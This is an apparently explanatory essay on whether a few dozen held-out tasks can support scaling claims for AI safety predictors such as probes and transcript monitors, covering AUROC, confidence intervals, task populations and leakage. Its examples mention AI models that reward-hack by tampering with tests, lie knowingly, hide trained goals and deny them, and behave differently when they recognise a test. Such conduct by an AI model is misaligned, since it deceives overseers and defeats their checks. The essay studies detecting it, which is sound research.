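# Can a few dozen held-out tasks support scaling claims in AI safety research?

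## Safety predictors, held-out tasks and training data

A safety predictor is a trained system that scores whether an AI model's input, output or internal state involves unsafe behaviour. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The behaviour might be deception, help with a harmful request, sycophancy (siding with a user over the truth) or reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) defines reward hacking as achieving high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. A typical case is a coding agent that tampers with the tests instead of fixing the program. Developers want predictors because people cannot check everything a model produces. The OpenAI post calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review 10,000 lines of complex code.

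Some developers already run predictors on their own models' activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of lightweight classifiers followed by a model-based reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, the first layer errs on the side of false alarms, and OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity it doesn't flag for review to check for misses.

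### Probes, transcript monitors and activation oracles

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations as input and returns a score. Because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two designs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the simpler probe is a weighted sum with 3,584 weights, one for each of the last token's activations at a single layer. The larger probe covers every layer and every token, and has 100,352 weights. One of their datasets pairs short factual statements, such as the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and a false version with "Marine Corps" in place of "Army".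 Training adjusts the weights until true and false statements get different scores.

A transcript monitor is a language model that reads a record of what another model wrote and did. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 the record of an agent's work up to a certain step, without the agent's private reasoning, and had it rate how suspicious that step was from 0 to 100. Developers can use such a monitor with just a suitable prompt or train it further on labelled transcripts. It needs no access to activations, but each judgment requires running a large model, and the monitor has no evidence to use when a lie leaves no trace in the text, for example when a lying model and a truthful one give the same denial word for word.

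An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested theirs on models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. They ran such a model on a prompt, copied its activations, and asked the oracle for the word, adding the copied activations to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in the question. An oracle's score is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked a yes-or-no question. Unlike a probe, which detects only the property in its training labels, an oracle can take a new question for each new behaviour.

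### Why the amount of data matters

Training examples cost money, and Wu and Wei point out that each new model needs its own probe and therefore new labels. They add that how well the probe will work can't be predicted from the model or the labels. A team with 10,000 labels has to decide whether to pay for 100,000 or spend the money on a different probe design. The stakes are higher for larger projects. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train a large model that answers questions about other models' behaviour. The plan has stages, like the series from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so that researchers can check at each stage whether the project is on track. This works only if improvement at a small scale helps predict improvement at the next.

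Published results so far are encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between about 3,000 and 153,000 transcripts and tested them on 14 scenarios in which an agent may be pursuing a hidden side task. Performance was still rising at the largest training set. The shorter post version of Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* goes further than the paper and suggests that more training "could yield predictable improvements". *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, tests it on five evaluations, and reports that performance rises smoothly with the size of the training set. Fourteen scenarios and five evaluations are a small basis for a general claim about training data, so the testing procedure deserves a close look.

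### Tasks, items and AUROC

A task is a detection problem with its own data, such as spotting sycophancy in advice conversations. An item is one scored example within a task, such as a single conversation labelled for whether the assistant was sycophantic. A task is held out if the researchers used nothing from it to train the predictor or choose its design. Held-out tasks matter because a predictor can score well on familiar data by exploiting quirks, such as a recurring phrase, and then fail on a behaviour for which nobody collected labels.

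The usual measure of success is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. It is the chance that the predictor scores a random positive (unsafe) item above a random negative (safe) one. Suppose a task has six items:

| Item | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.9 |
| B | unsafe | 0.7 |
| C | safe | 0.6 |
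| D | unsafe | 0.4 |
| E | safe | 0.3 |
| F | safe | 0.1 |

Three unsafe and three safe items make nine pairs. The unsafe item has the higher score in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect predictor gets 1. Some researchers instead report 1 − AUROC, which Wu and Wei call probe error. Here it is 0.11. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports average AUROCs across its evaluations of 0.796 for activation oracles, 0.828 for an external transcript monitor and 0.907 for its own method.

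AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would not change it. This makes it convenient for comparing predictors, but it doesn't determine the alarm threshold that a monitor needs in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a change to the training objective that lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of unsafe cases it caught from 78% to 81%, at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 10%. The experiment was exploratory and used test results that the researchers had already inspected, and a version aimed at 5% false alarms did badly. The result is good evidence that detection at a chosen threshold can improve while AUROC falls, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

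Averaging AUROC over tasks can also hide differences in how scores are scaled from task to task. If the unsafe item scores 0.9 and the safe one 0.8 in one task, and they score 0.3 and 0.2 in another, each task has an AUROC of 1, and so does the average. Pooling the four items lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the second task's unsafe item scores below the first task's safe one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that averaging over conversations corresponds to a monitor with a separate threshold for each conversation, while a deployed monitor has one threshold for all of them. The same holds for tasks. If average AUROC rises with training data, ranking within tasks has improved, but a developer who must set a single threshold for all tasks may see less of the benefit.

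Scaling claims about data concern the gain, which is the change in a task's AUROC when the predictor trains on more data. If a probe scores 0.80 on a task after 1,000 examples and 0.86 after 10,000, the gain is 0.06.

Any measured AUROC or gain depends on which items were in the test. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of this sampling. For a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.8, tested on 100 unsafe and 100 safe items, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.03, so a measured 0.77 or 0.83 would be unremarkable. With 20 items of each kind, the standard error is about 0.07.

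A 95% confidence interval turns this into a range, made by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. It typically extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Many machine learning papers use the bootstrap instead of this formula. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies probes that flag when an agent is about to leak information, does this in the common way. It draws groups of related test cases at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the AUROC. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. One of its probes scored 0.82 on the test episodes, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is consistent with either a mediocre detector or an excellent one.

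### Why there are so few tasks

More items would narrow intervals like that one, and they are often easy to produce because a script can generate thousands of similar ones. New tasks are harder to create because researchers have to get a model to show the behaviour, label each case as safe or unsafe, and check that the labels capture the intended distinction.

Examples of deception are hard to collect because models rarely deceive anyone unprompted. Hollinsworth and colleagues had models play deception games, instructed or pressured them to lie, and wrote long transcripts of a disreputable assistant for a model to finish with a final turn. Tests of hidden knowledge can require fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The secret-word task of Karvonen and colleagues used 20 separately fine-tuned models, one per word. Anthropic studied the effect of training data on four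 models but did not run its secret-knowledge tests on all four, because each test required an intensive round of fine-tuning.

Labelling is a deeper problem, at least for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling an output strategically deceptive makes a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers often cannot support. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be producing an automatic response learned in training. A model in a fictional scenario may be role-playing. A prompt that seems to induce a lie sometimes changes what the model believes, so the output is not a lie. They conclude that the field lacks the confidently labelled examples needed to evaluate deception detectors.

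Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by narrowing the target to knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. This makes labelling feasible, though it still takes effort. In one test, they asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times without any pressure and kept a question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a misleading hint and sampled up to 16 times, looking for both an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model. Smith and colleagues had considered the move from deception to falsehood. They expected it to help somewhat but to run into mostly similar problems, though they were less confident of this than of their main argument.

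A low score can still be hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on eight models that had been trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. On one, named for underperforming at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. The researchers found signs that this model did not necessarily believe, in that context, that it had the goal. If it did not, its denials were not lies and the labels were wrong. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The explanation seems plausible to me only as far as the follow-up supports it, since it came after a disappointing result and nobody could have inferred it from the score.

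A usable task must also leave room for improvement. Wu and Wei found that probes came close to the maximum on some public safety datasets after only 32 labels, while other datasets ran out of labels before performance levelled off. Neither kind of dataset can show how probes would perform with a million labels, so they built six of their own. Tasks also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

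Evaluations remain small. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses test sets ranging from 1,500 items for sycophancy down to 40 for reward hacking, and warns that scores on the small ones may be noisy.

### An imaginary study

Suppose researchers train a safety predictor four times, on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 examples, and change nothing else. They test each version on the same 30 held-out tasks, with 200 items per task, and compute an AUROC for each version on each task.

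The between-task spread, the standard deviation of the true gains across tasks, is 0.05 AUROC. More data helps some tasks more than others, and this spread would remain even if every task had unlimited items. The measurement noise, the standard error of the measured gain on a single task, is 0.04. All these figures are invented, but the noise is realistic for 200 items, because each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.03 and a gain is the difference between two of them.

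Together, the two sources of variation give the measured gains a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.04²), or about 0.064. Dividing by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error of the average gain, 0.064/√30, or about 0.012. If the average gain were 0.03, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. This calculation treats the 30 tasks as independent random draws from a larger population, which real collections of tasks seldom are. The study's power, its chance of detecting a gain of a given size, also depends on the standard error.

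Now suppose that the average AUROC over the 30 tasks rises as the training set grows. What may the study's authors conclude?

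## What a scaling claim asserts and what it must assume

The researchers in the imaginary study could conclude several different things, because "performance improves with more training data" has several readings. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, complain about a similar sentence. Most abstracts that present a new classification method end by reporting that it beat existing methods on real datasets, and the papers often leave the tested hypothesis undefined. A scaling claim can take at least five forms, which get harder to support in roughly this order:

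1. More data helped on these tasks.
2. More data helps on average on tasks of this kind.
3. More data will help on most single new tasks.
4. Performance follows a formula.
5. The improvement continues beyond the tested range, or into deployment.

### Five claims about the same 30 tasks

Suppose the average AUROC in the imaginary study is 0.80 after 1,000 examples and 0.83 after 1,000,000, a gain of 0.03. If the researchers claim only that more data helped on these 30 tasks, the between-task spread doesn't add to the uncertainty, because a repeat of the study would use the same tasks with new items. Measurement noise alone gives a standard error of 0.04/√30, or about 0.007, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.044. AUROC may still have fallen on some of the 30 tasks.

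Some researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares systems that decide which language model should handle a request. It uses the first 100 of 367 eligible tasks for one benchmark, and it makes every inference conditional on the tasks evaluated. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses 24 tasks picked by hand from three test suites and presents the results for each suite as estimates over that fixed subset.

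If the claim is about tasks of this kind, the 30 tasks are a sample, and the spread across them adds to the uncertainty. The standard error rises to 0.012, and the interval widens to roughly 0.01 to 0.05. In a close case, this changes the conclusion. With a measured gain of 0.02, the interval would run from 0.006 to 0.034 for the fixed tasks, but from −0.003 to 0.043 for tasks of this kind, which includes zero. The researchers could then conclude that more data helped on their 30 tasks, but not that it helps on such tasks in general.

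A developer with one new behaviour to detect cares less about the average gain than about the gain on that behaviour. If the true gains follow a normal distribution with an average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05, more data would help on about 73% of new tasks and hurt on the other 27%. The average is itself uncertain, so the share that benefits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. The claim that more data helps on most tasks holds across that range, but a prediction interval for the gain on one new task would include losses.

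A formula has to give the size of the improvement at each amount of data. Suppose the average AUROC rises by 0.01 with each tenfold increase in data, from 0.80 to 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits these numbers perfectly. A curve on which each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before gives 0.800, 0.817, 0.826 and 0.830. Within the tested range, the curve and the line differ by at most about 0.007. That is roughly one standard error even for the fixed tasks, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the study's results.

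Outside the fitted range, the line gives an AUROC of 0.84 at 10 million examples and 0.86 at a billion, while the flattening curve never exceeds about 0.834. A claim that the improvement continues therefore needs evidence from larger training sets than those used to fit the formula. Extending the claim to deployment is a further step, because real activity mixes tasks in unknown proportions and the monitor may need one alarm threshold for all of them.

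The five claims are only roughly ordered. A formula can fit the average perfectly while a quarter of the tasks get worse, so evidence for a formula is not necessarily evidence about individual tasks.

### Six premises

Getting from the measured rise to one of these claims takes some or all of the following premises:

1. The tasks were held out.
2. There were enough tasks to distinguish the gain from chance variation.
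3. The tasks represent the ones that the claim is about.
4. The amount of data caused the gain, rather than something that changed along with it.
5. The trend continues beyond the tested conditions.
6. Nobody picked the analysis after seeing the results.

| Claim | Held out | Enough tasks | Representative | Data the cause | Trend continues | Analysis not picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
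| Helped on these tasks | only if the claim calls them new | no, but enough items | no | yes | no | yes |
| Helps on average on this kind | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Will help on most single new tasks | yes | yes, to estimate the spread too | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Follows a formula for this kind | yes | yes | yes | yes | between tested sizes | yes |
| Continues further or into deployment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

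A predictor can improve on a task that leaked into its training data, so the narrowest claim can still hold after a leak if nobody presents the task as unfamiliar. Wider claims require that the task did not leak. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for treating a strong benchmark score as a sign of broader ability: the model did not train on the benchmark's data, and it learned the concepts the benchmark's designers intended. Researchers often cannot tell whether the first condition holds because today's training sets are so large.

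All five claims require that the extra data caused the improvement, because "helped" is a causal word. The researchers in the imaginary study changed only the number of examples, but they trained just one predictor at each size. If the million examples happened to be a lucky draw, all 30 tasks could improve together, and the standard errors above would miss it because they reflect only differences between tasks and between items. Boulesteix and colleagues point out that a biologist who will use one trained classifier wants to know how that classifier performs, whereas a researcher who recommends a training method is making a claim about its average performance over many possible training samples. A scaling claim recommends a method, so it too is about average performance over training samples.

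The premise about representative tasks can fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they put the list before the question, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original wording but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra". The usual error bar for 500 trials is only about 4 percentage points either way, because it covers the random choice of lists but not the choices the researchers held constant, such as the order of the prompt and the words to be counted. GPT-4 is an old model, and its trouble with counting is no guide to current ones, but the statistical problem has not changed.

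Ball and colleagues trace this mistake to a thought experiment from research on language. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and verbs and test people on them. One finds that people do better on nouns, and the other finds that they do better on verbs. Both results are statistically significant, even though there is no difference across all nouns and verbs. Each result would hold up with new participants but not with new words. Two teams with their own sets of deception tasks could disagree about training data in the same way, no matter how many items each team used.

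Having enough tasks does not make up for a lack of variety in other respects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a language model acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems (a model together with its scaffold), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. The benchmarks covered few scaffolds, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Similarly, if the imaginary study's predictor monitors a single language model, having enough tasks does not make up for the lack of other models in a claim about predictors for them.

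### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3), a formal treatment of generalizing from tested questions to similar ones. The report defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The best estimate of both may be the same number, such as 78%, but the uncertainty differs.

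A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. For benchmark accuracy, this inconsistency is the only source of uncertainty, because a repeat would use the same questions. Generalized accuracy adds another source, since a different set of questions might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the average score as the sum of the two parts, divided by the number of questions:

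variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions

In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within a question is 1/6 for a single answer. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces only the variance within a question. For a benchmark of 100 questions, this gives the following standard errors:

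| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.029 |

Many evaluators calculate the standard error for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of AI 800-3, says this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The formula counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty even when the questions are fixed. *New Report* also says that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a gain of 0.02 in the imaginary study would be clear for the 30 tasks but unclear for others like them.

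### How a generalized linear mixed model works

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate an alternative to plain averaging, the generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. It starts from the individual answers, each marked right or wrong, and treats every answer as the toss of a weighted coin. The chance of a right answer, p, depends on which model is answering and which question it faces. Since p has to stay between 0 and 1, a typical GLMM for such data works with the log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.4. In a simple version:

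log-odds of a right answer = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, where average difficulty is set to 0. Its chance is 60% on a question one unit harder and 92% on one a unit easier.

The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats each language model's ability as a fixed number and the question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Software estimates the abilities and the width of the curve by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable. Because all the language models answer the same questions, each one's answers help to show how hard each question is.

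To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages a model's chance of success over the whole bell curve of difficulties, including those that no benchmark question has. With a standard deviation of 1, the example model's generalized accuracy is about 77%. The analyst can add other terms in the same way. Hardy and colleagues include one for the scaffold and others for particular combinations, such as a model that does unusually well with one scaffold.

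Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If difficulties don't follow the assumed curve, the intervals can be wrong, although a GLMM provides some ways to check.

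The fitted models also showed where the variation came from. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid, had nearly the same average score for a set of models, roughly 83%. The models' results on the table problems were more consistent within each question but varied more from question to question. By Miller's formula, new questions therefore improve an estimate of generalized accuracy relatively more on the table task, while repeated answers improve it relatively more on the logic task.

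A scaling study needs the same distinction one level up, with tasks in the place of questions. AUROC is not a right-or-wrong record, so a simpler model will do for the imaginary study:

measured gain on a task = average gain + that task's own deviation + measurement noise

Even with unlimited items per task, and so no noise within tasks, the standard error of the average gain for tasks of this kind would be 0.05/√30, or about 0.009. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary of AI 800-3, lists small benchmarks among the cases in which the report favours GLMMs. A set of 30 tasks is small, but it also gives an analyst little chance to check the shape of the bell curve.

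### Is there a population of tasks?

The researchers used 30 deception-detection tasks that they knew how to build. They could not have drawn them at random from a list of all such tasks, because nobody has one. Miller acknowledges the same problem with evaluation questions and asks readers to suppose that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population.

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, reject this kind of supposition. They write about criminology, where researchers often study whichever cases are available, such as the current residents of one shelter for abused women. A researcher could treat those residents as the whole population, which is legitimate but permits no conclusions about anyone else. The researcher could treat them as a random sample of residents from all the shelters in the area, which is probably false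 because admissions policies differ between shelters and change over time. Or the researcher could imagine a population of all the residents that the same social processes might have produced, but Berk and Freedman write that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

They extend the criticism to random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the true effects in published studies as random draws from a larger collection of effects. The imaginary study uses the same model with tasks in place of studies, so their question applies directly. What is the larger collection of potential tasks, and why would the tasks at hand be a random sample of it?

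Their objection affects the error bars. In one simulation, probation officers cite an offender for a violation with probability 0.5 if they cited the previous one, and 0.1 otherwise. For a sample of 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038. The correct figure is 0.058, about 50% larger, because the cases are not independent. Safety tasks can have the same problem, because researchers who get one sycophancy test to work tend to build the next one from it, and teams borrow each other's scenarios.

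The reply is that a claim about new tasks presupposes a population whether or not anyone describes it. A researcher who writes that more data improves deception detection is making a claim about tasks outside the test set, even if the statistics leave out the population those tasks come from. *The generalizability crisis* makes this argument about psychology, where researchers routinely treat their participants as a random sample but rarely do the same for stimuli or tasks, even when they clearly intend to generalize over them. This can greatly increase false positives and lead to sweeping conclusions that have little connection to the numbers.

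Both sides can accept that statistical conclusions about new tasks require a population. Berk and Freedman make this point about the shelter. The two sides still disagree about whether a described process can replace a random draw. Boulesteix and colleagues assume random draws from a stated area of application, "for simplicity", and admit that real selection is questionable, since researchers may search their favourite database first. Hardy and colleagues treat tasks as draws from each benchmark's process of construction and grading. They add that this limits what they can infer, because generalizing to new tasks built in the same way does not establish that a benchmark represents real-world use.

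The objection that a task population is imaginary is much weaker when the population is defined by a process that someone can run again. *ASSERT* (2026) describes a system that generates test cases from an audit design and scores the resulting transcripts, so anyone with the system can produce more of its population. But the confidence intervals cover only the transcripts that the design would produce, and drawing more of them cannot show whether the generator favours scenarios that are easy to construct, so the population may still be the wrong one for the claim. Test cases from one template can also resemble each other, which makes the intervals too narrow.

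Berk and Freedman first recommend using real random sampling whenever possible, which it sometimes is for safety tasks. If the researchers in the imaginary study had listed 90 tasks they could build and chosen 30 at random, the interval from 0.01 to 0.05 would apply to those 90. It would be slightly too wide, because 30 tasks are a third of the list. If they used the 30 tasks they had, the interval shows how uncertain the average would be if the tasks were independent random draws. This is still useful, mostly as a warning, because a gain that is indistinguishable from zero even under such a generous assumption gives little support to a claim about new tasks. If the gain is distinguishable from zero, the researchers still need to argue that new tasks would resemble the ones they used.

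## What counts as a held-out task

A scaling claim about new tasks requires held-out tasks, but many papers use "held out" loosely. A team can hold out anything from a few items to an entire monitored model, and a predictor can do well at one of these levels and fail at another.

| What the team holds out | Example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Items | New conversations from a sycophancy dataset used in training | The dataset's format, topics and labelling method |
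| A source dataset | Another team's sycophancy dataset | The behaviour, and often the setting |
| A task | Sycophancy in code review, after training on advice conversations | The behaviour |
| A behaviour | Sycophancy, after training only on deception and reward hacking | The monitored model |
| A monitored model | Conversations from a model that supplied no training examples | Possibly everything else |

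A team can combine these, for example by testing a new behaviour in a new monitored model. Some studies also hold out larger models to test a formula fitted on smaller ones. Activation oracles complicate this because an oracle that recovers the original text from the activations may be able to answer questions about an unfamiliar task from the text alone.

### Strong on new items, weak on new sources

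In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking into one benchmark. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to read a record of another model's work and answer YES for reward hacking or NO for clean behaviour. On new items from the six sources in its training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.997. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions about reward hacking and related behaviours, it scored 0.445, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 0.587 Qwen3.5-4B scored before this training.

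In their main training experiment, Quan and colleagues held out one of six sources at a time, because a random split of items would leave each source's quirks in both the training and the test data. They trained on the other five sources and used the held-out one only for the final test, not to choose a threshold or a stopping point.

| Omitted source | Items | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Change |
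|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Training helped on five of the six sources, but the average gain of 0.036 depends on one of them, Jozdien. Without it, the average change would be about −0.005. The standard error across the six sources is about 0.05, so the average gain is weak evidence that training would help on a seventh source. The experiment also compares only two conditions, no training and training on a few thousand examples, so it doesn't produce a scaling curve.

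Leaving a source out of training can also leave out a type of behaviour or a model's writing style. Countdown-Code is the only one of the six sources with reward tampering, in which a model rewrites the code that checks its work, so the detector tested on it had never trained on that behaviour. It still scored 0.999, but the tampering was probably easy to spot, since the untrained model scored 0.969. The sources also differ in which model wrote the responses. For example, GPT-4o wrote those in School of Reward Hacks, and o4-mini wrote those in Countdown-Code. The drop of 0.140 on School of Reward Hacks could come from its tasks, its labels, GPT-4o's writing style or some mixture.

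*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar gap for probes that detect malicious prompts, across 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B as the monitored model, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test items came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

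The AUROC of 0.912 was calculated from the pooled scores of separately trained probes, so differences in scale between them may have lowered it. Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset would avoid this, but AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class. Accuracy also fell, by 1 to 25 percentage points, on the six datasets for which Fomin could compare testing on new items with omitting the whole dataset from training.

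Fomin then repeated the procedure with other monitored models, training new probes for each. One dataset, InjecAgent, consists of attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks at a fixed threshold, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A procedure that transfers to a new dataset on one monitored model may therefore fail on another.

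### Distance from the training data

A test can exclude the training datasets and still be close to them. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to cover a range of distances from the training data. It has 69 pairs of training and test datasets, called distribution shifts, in eight categories. The paper tests reward models trained to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

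Many of the shifts only made the test data very different from the training data. For example, a reward model based on the older LLaMA-30B reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history after training on Python problems. Other shifts tested for a specific mistake. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. Across all the test data, it chose the correct response 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a crude rule that picks the response with more predictable text. The 84% accuracy on history is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows instructions.

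The scaling trend also depended on the kind of shift. Larger models generalized better across the large shifts, but on average they did no better on the probing shifts, which were designed to expose mistakes. A team that had tested only large shifts would have reported a benefit of scale and missed this exception.

Clymer and colleagues then built a benchmark from 15 diverse shifts on which standard training generalized poorly. Even the best method they tried was close to chance, or worse, on six of the 15. Because they selected the shifts for difficulty, that proportion does not estimate how often generalization fails across tasks in general. The shifts are also not independent, since eight use the same training dataset.

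A 2026 experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows the effect of distance more directly, although it concerns training a model to behave well, not training a detector. The experiment compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well-behaved actions, the second on documents about AI systems that misbehave, and the third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning. The document stage is called midtraining because it comes between general pretraining and this later training.

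The difference between the copies shrank as the tests moved away from the documents:

- **Questions behind the documents.** The copies scored in the expected order, with a clear difference between them.
- **Questions based on a safety textbook.** The difference was smaller.
- **Chat evaluations.** The copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on five of seven tests.
- **Agentic evaluations.** The three averages were not significantly different.

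A team that used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the method works. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. They cover one model and one kind of document, and the later reasoning training may have overwritten much of the effect.

### Leakage through design choices

Test tasks can leak into a predictor's design even if the predictor never trains on them. This happens, for example, when researchers choose the prompt, layer or checkpoint (a version of the predictor saved during training) that scores best on those tasks.

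*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on one such choice. The paper trained deception probes by giving a model the same factual statements under an honest instruction and a deceptive one. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. With the default wording, the mean AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. Using the probe that did best on a small validation set raised the mean to 0.721. Picking the best probe separately for each test dataset gave 0.797, more than three times the gain over the default.

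Natarajan and colleagues present the higher figure as a ceiling found in hindsight. They argue that different kinds of deception need different instructions, and experiments on synthetic data support this, so some of the extra improvement is probably real. But we can't tell from the figure alone whether an instruction was a good match or a lucky one. Even the 0.721 involves some task-level leakage, because they chose the probe using a validation set that contained 50 items from each of three of the ten test datasets, though they never reused those items for testing.

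Suppose the imaginary study compares 20 equally good designs, and each design's AUROC on each task has a standard error of 0.03. The best of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best design separately for each task would therefore inflate the average AUROC by about 0.056 through luck alone. Picking one design for all 30 tasks would inflate it by only about 0.01, because most of the luck averages out across tasks.

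The inflation is larger if the claim is about new tasks. If each design suits some tasks better than others, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will score highest partly because it happens to suit these 30. The inflation is then about 0.02, and unlimited items per task would reduce it only to 0.017. These figures assume the designs' errors are independent. Real designs tested on the same items share many of their errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

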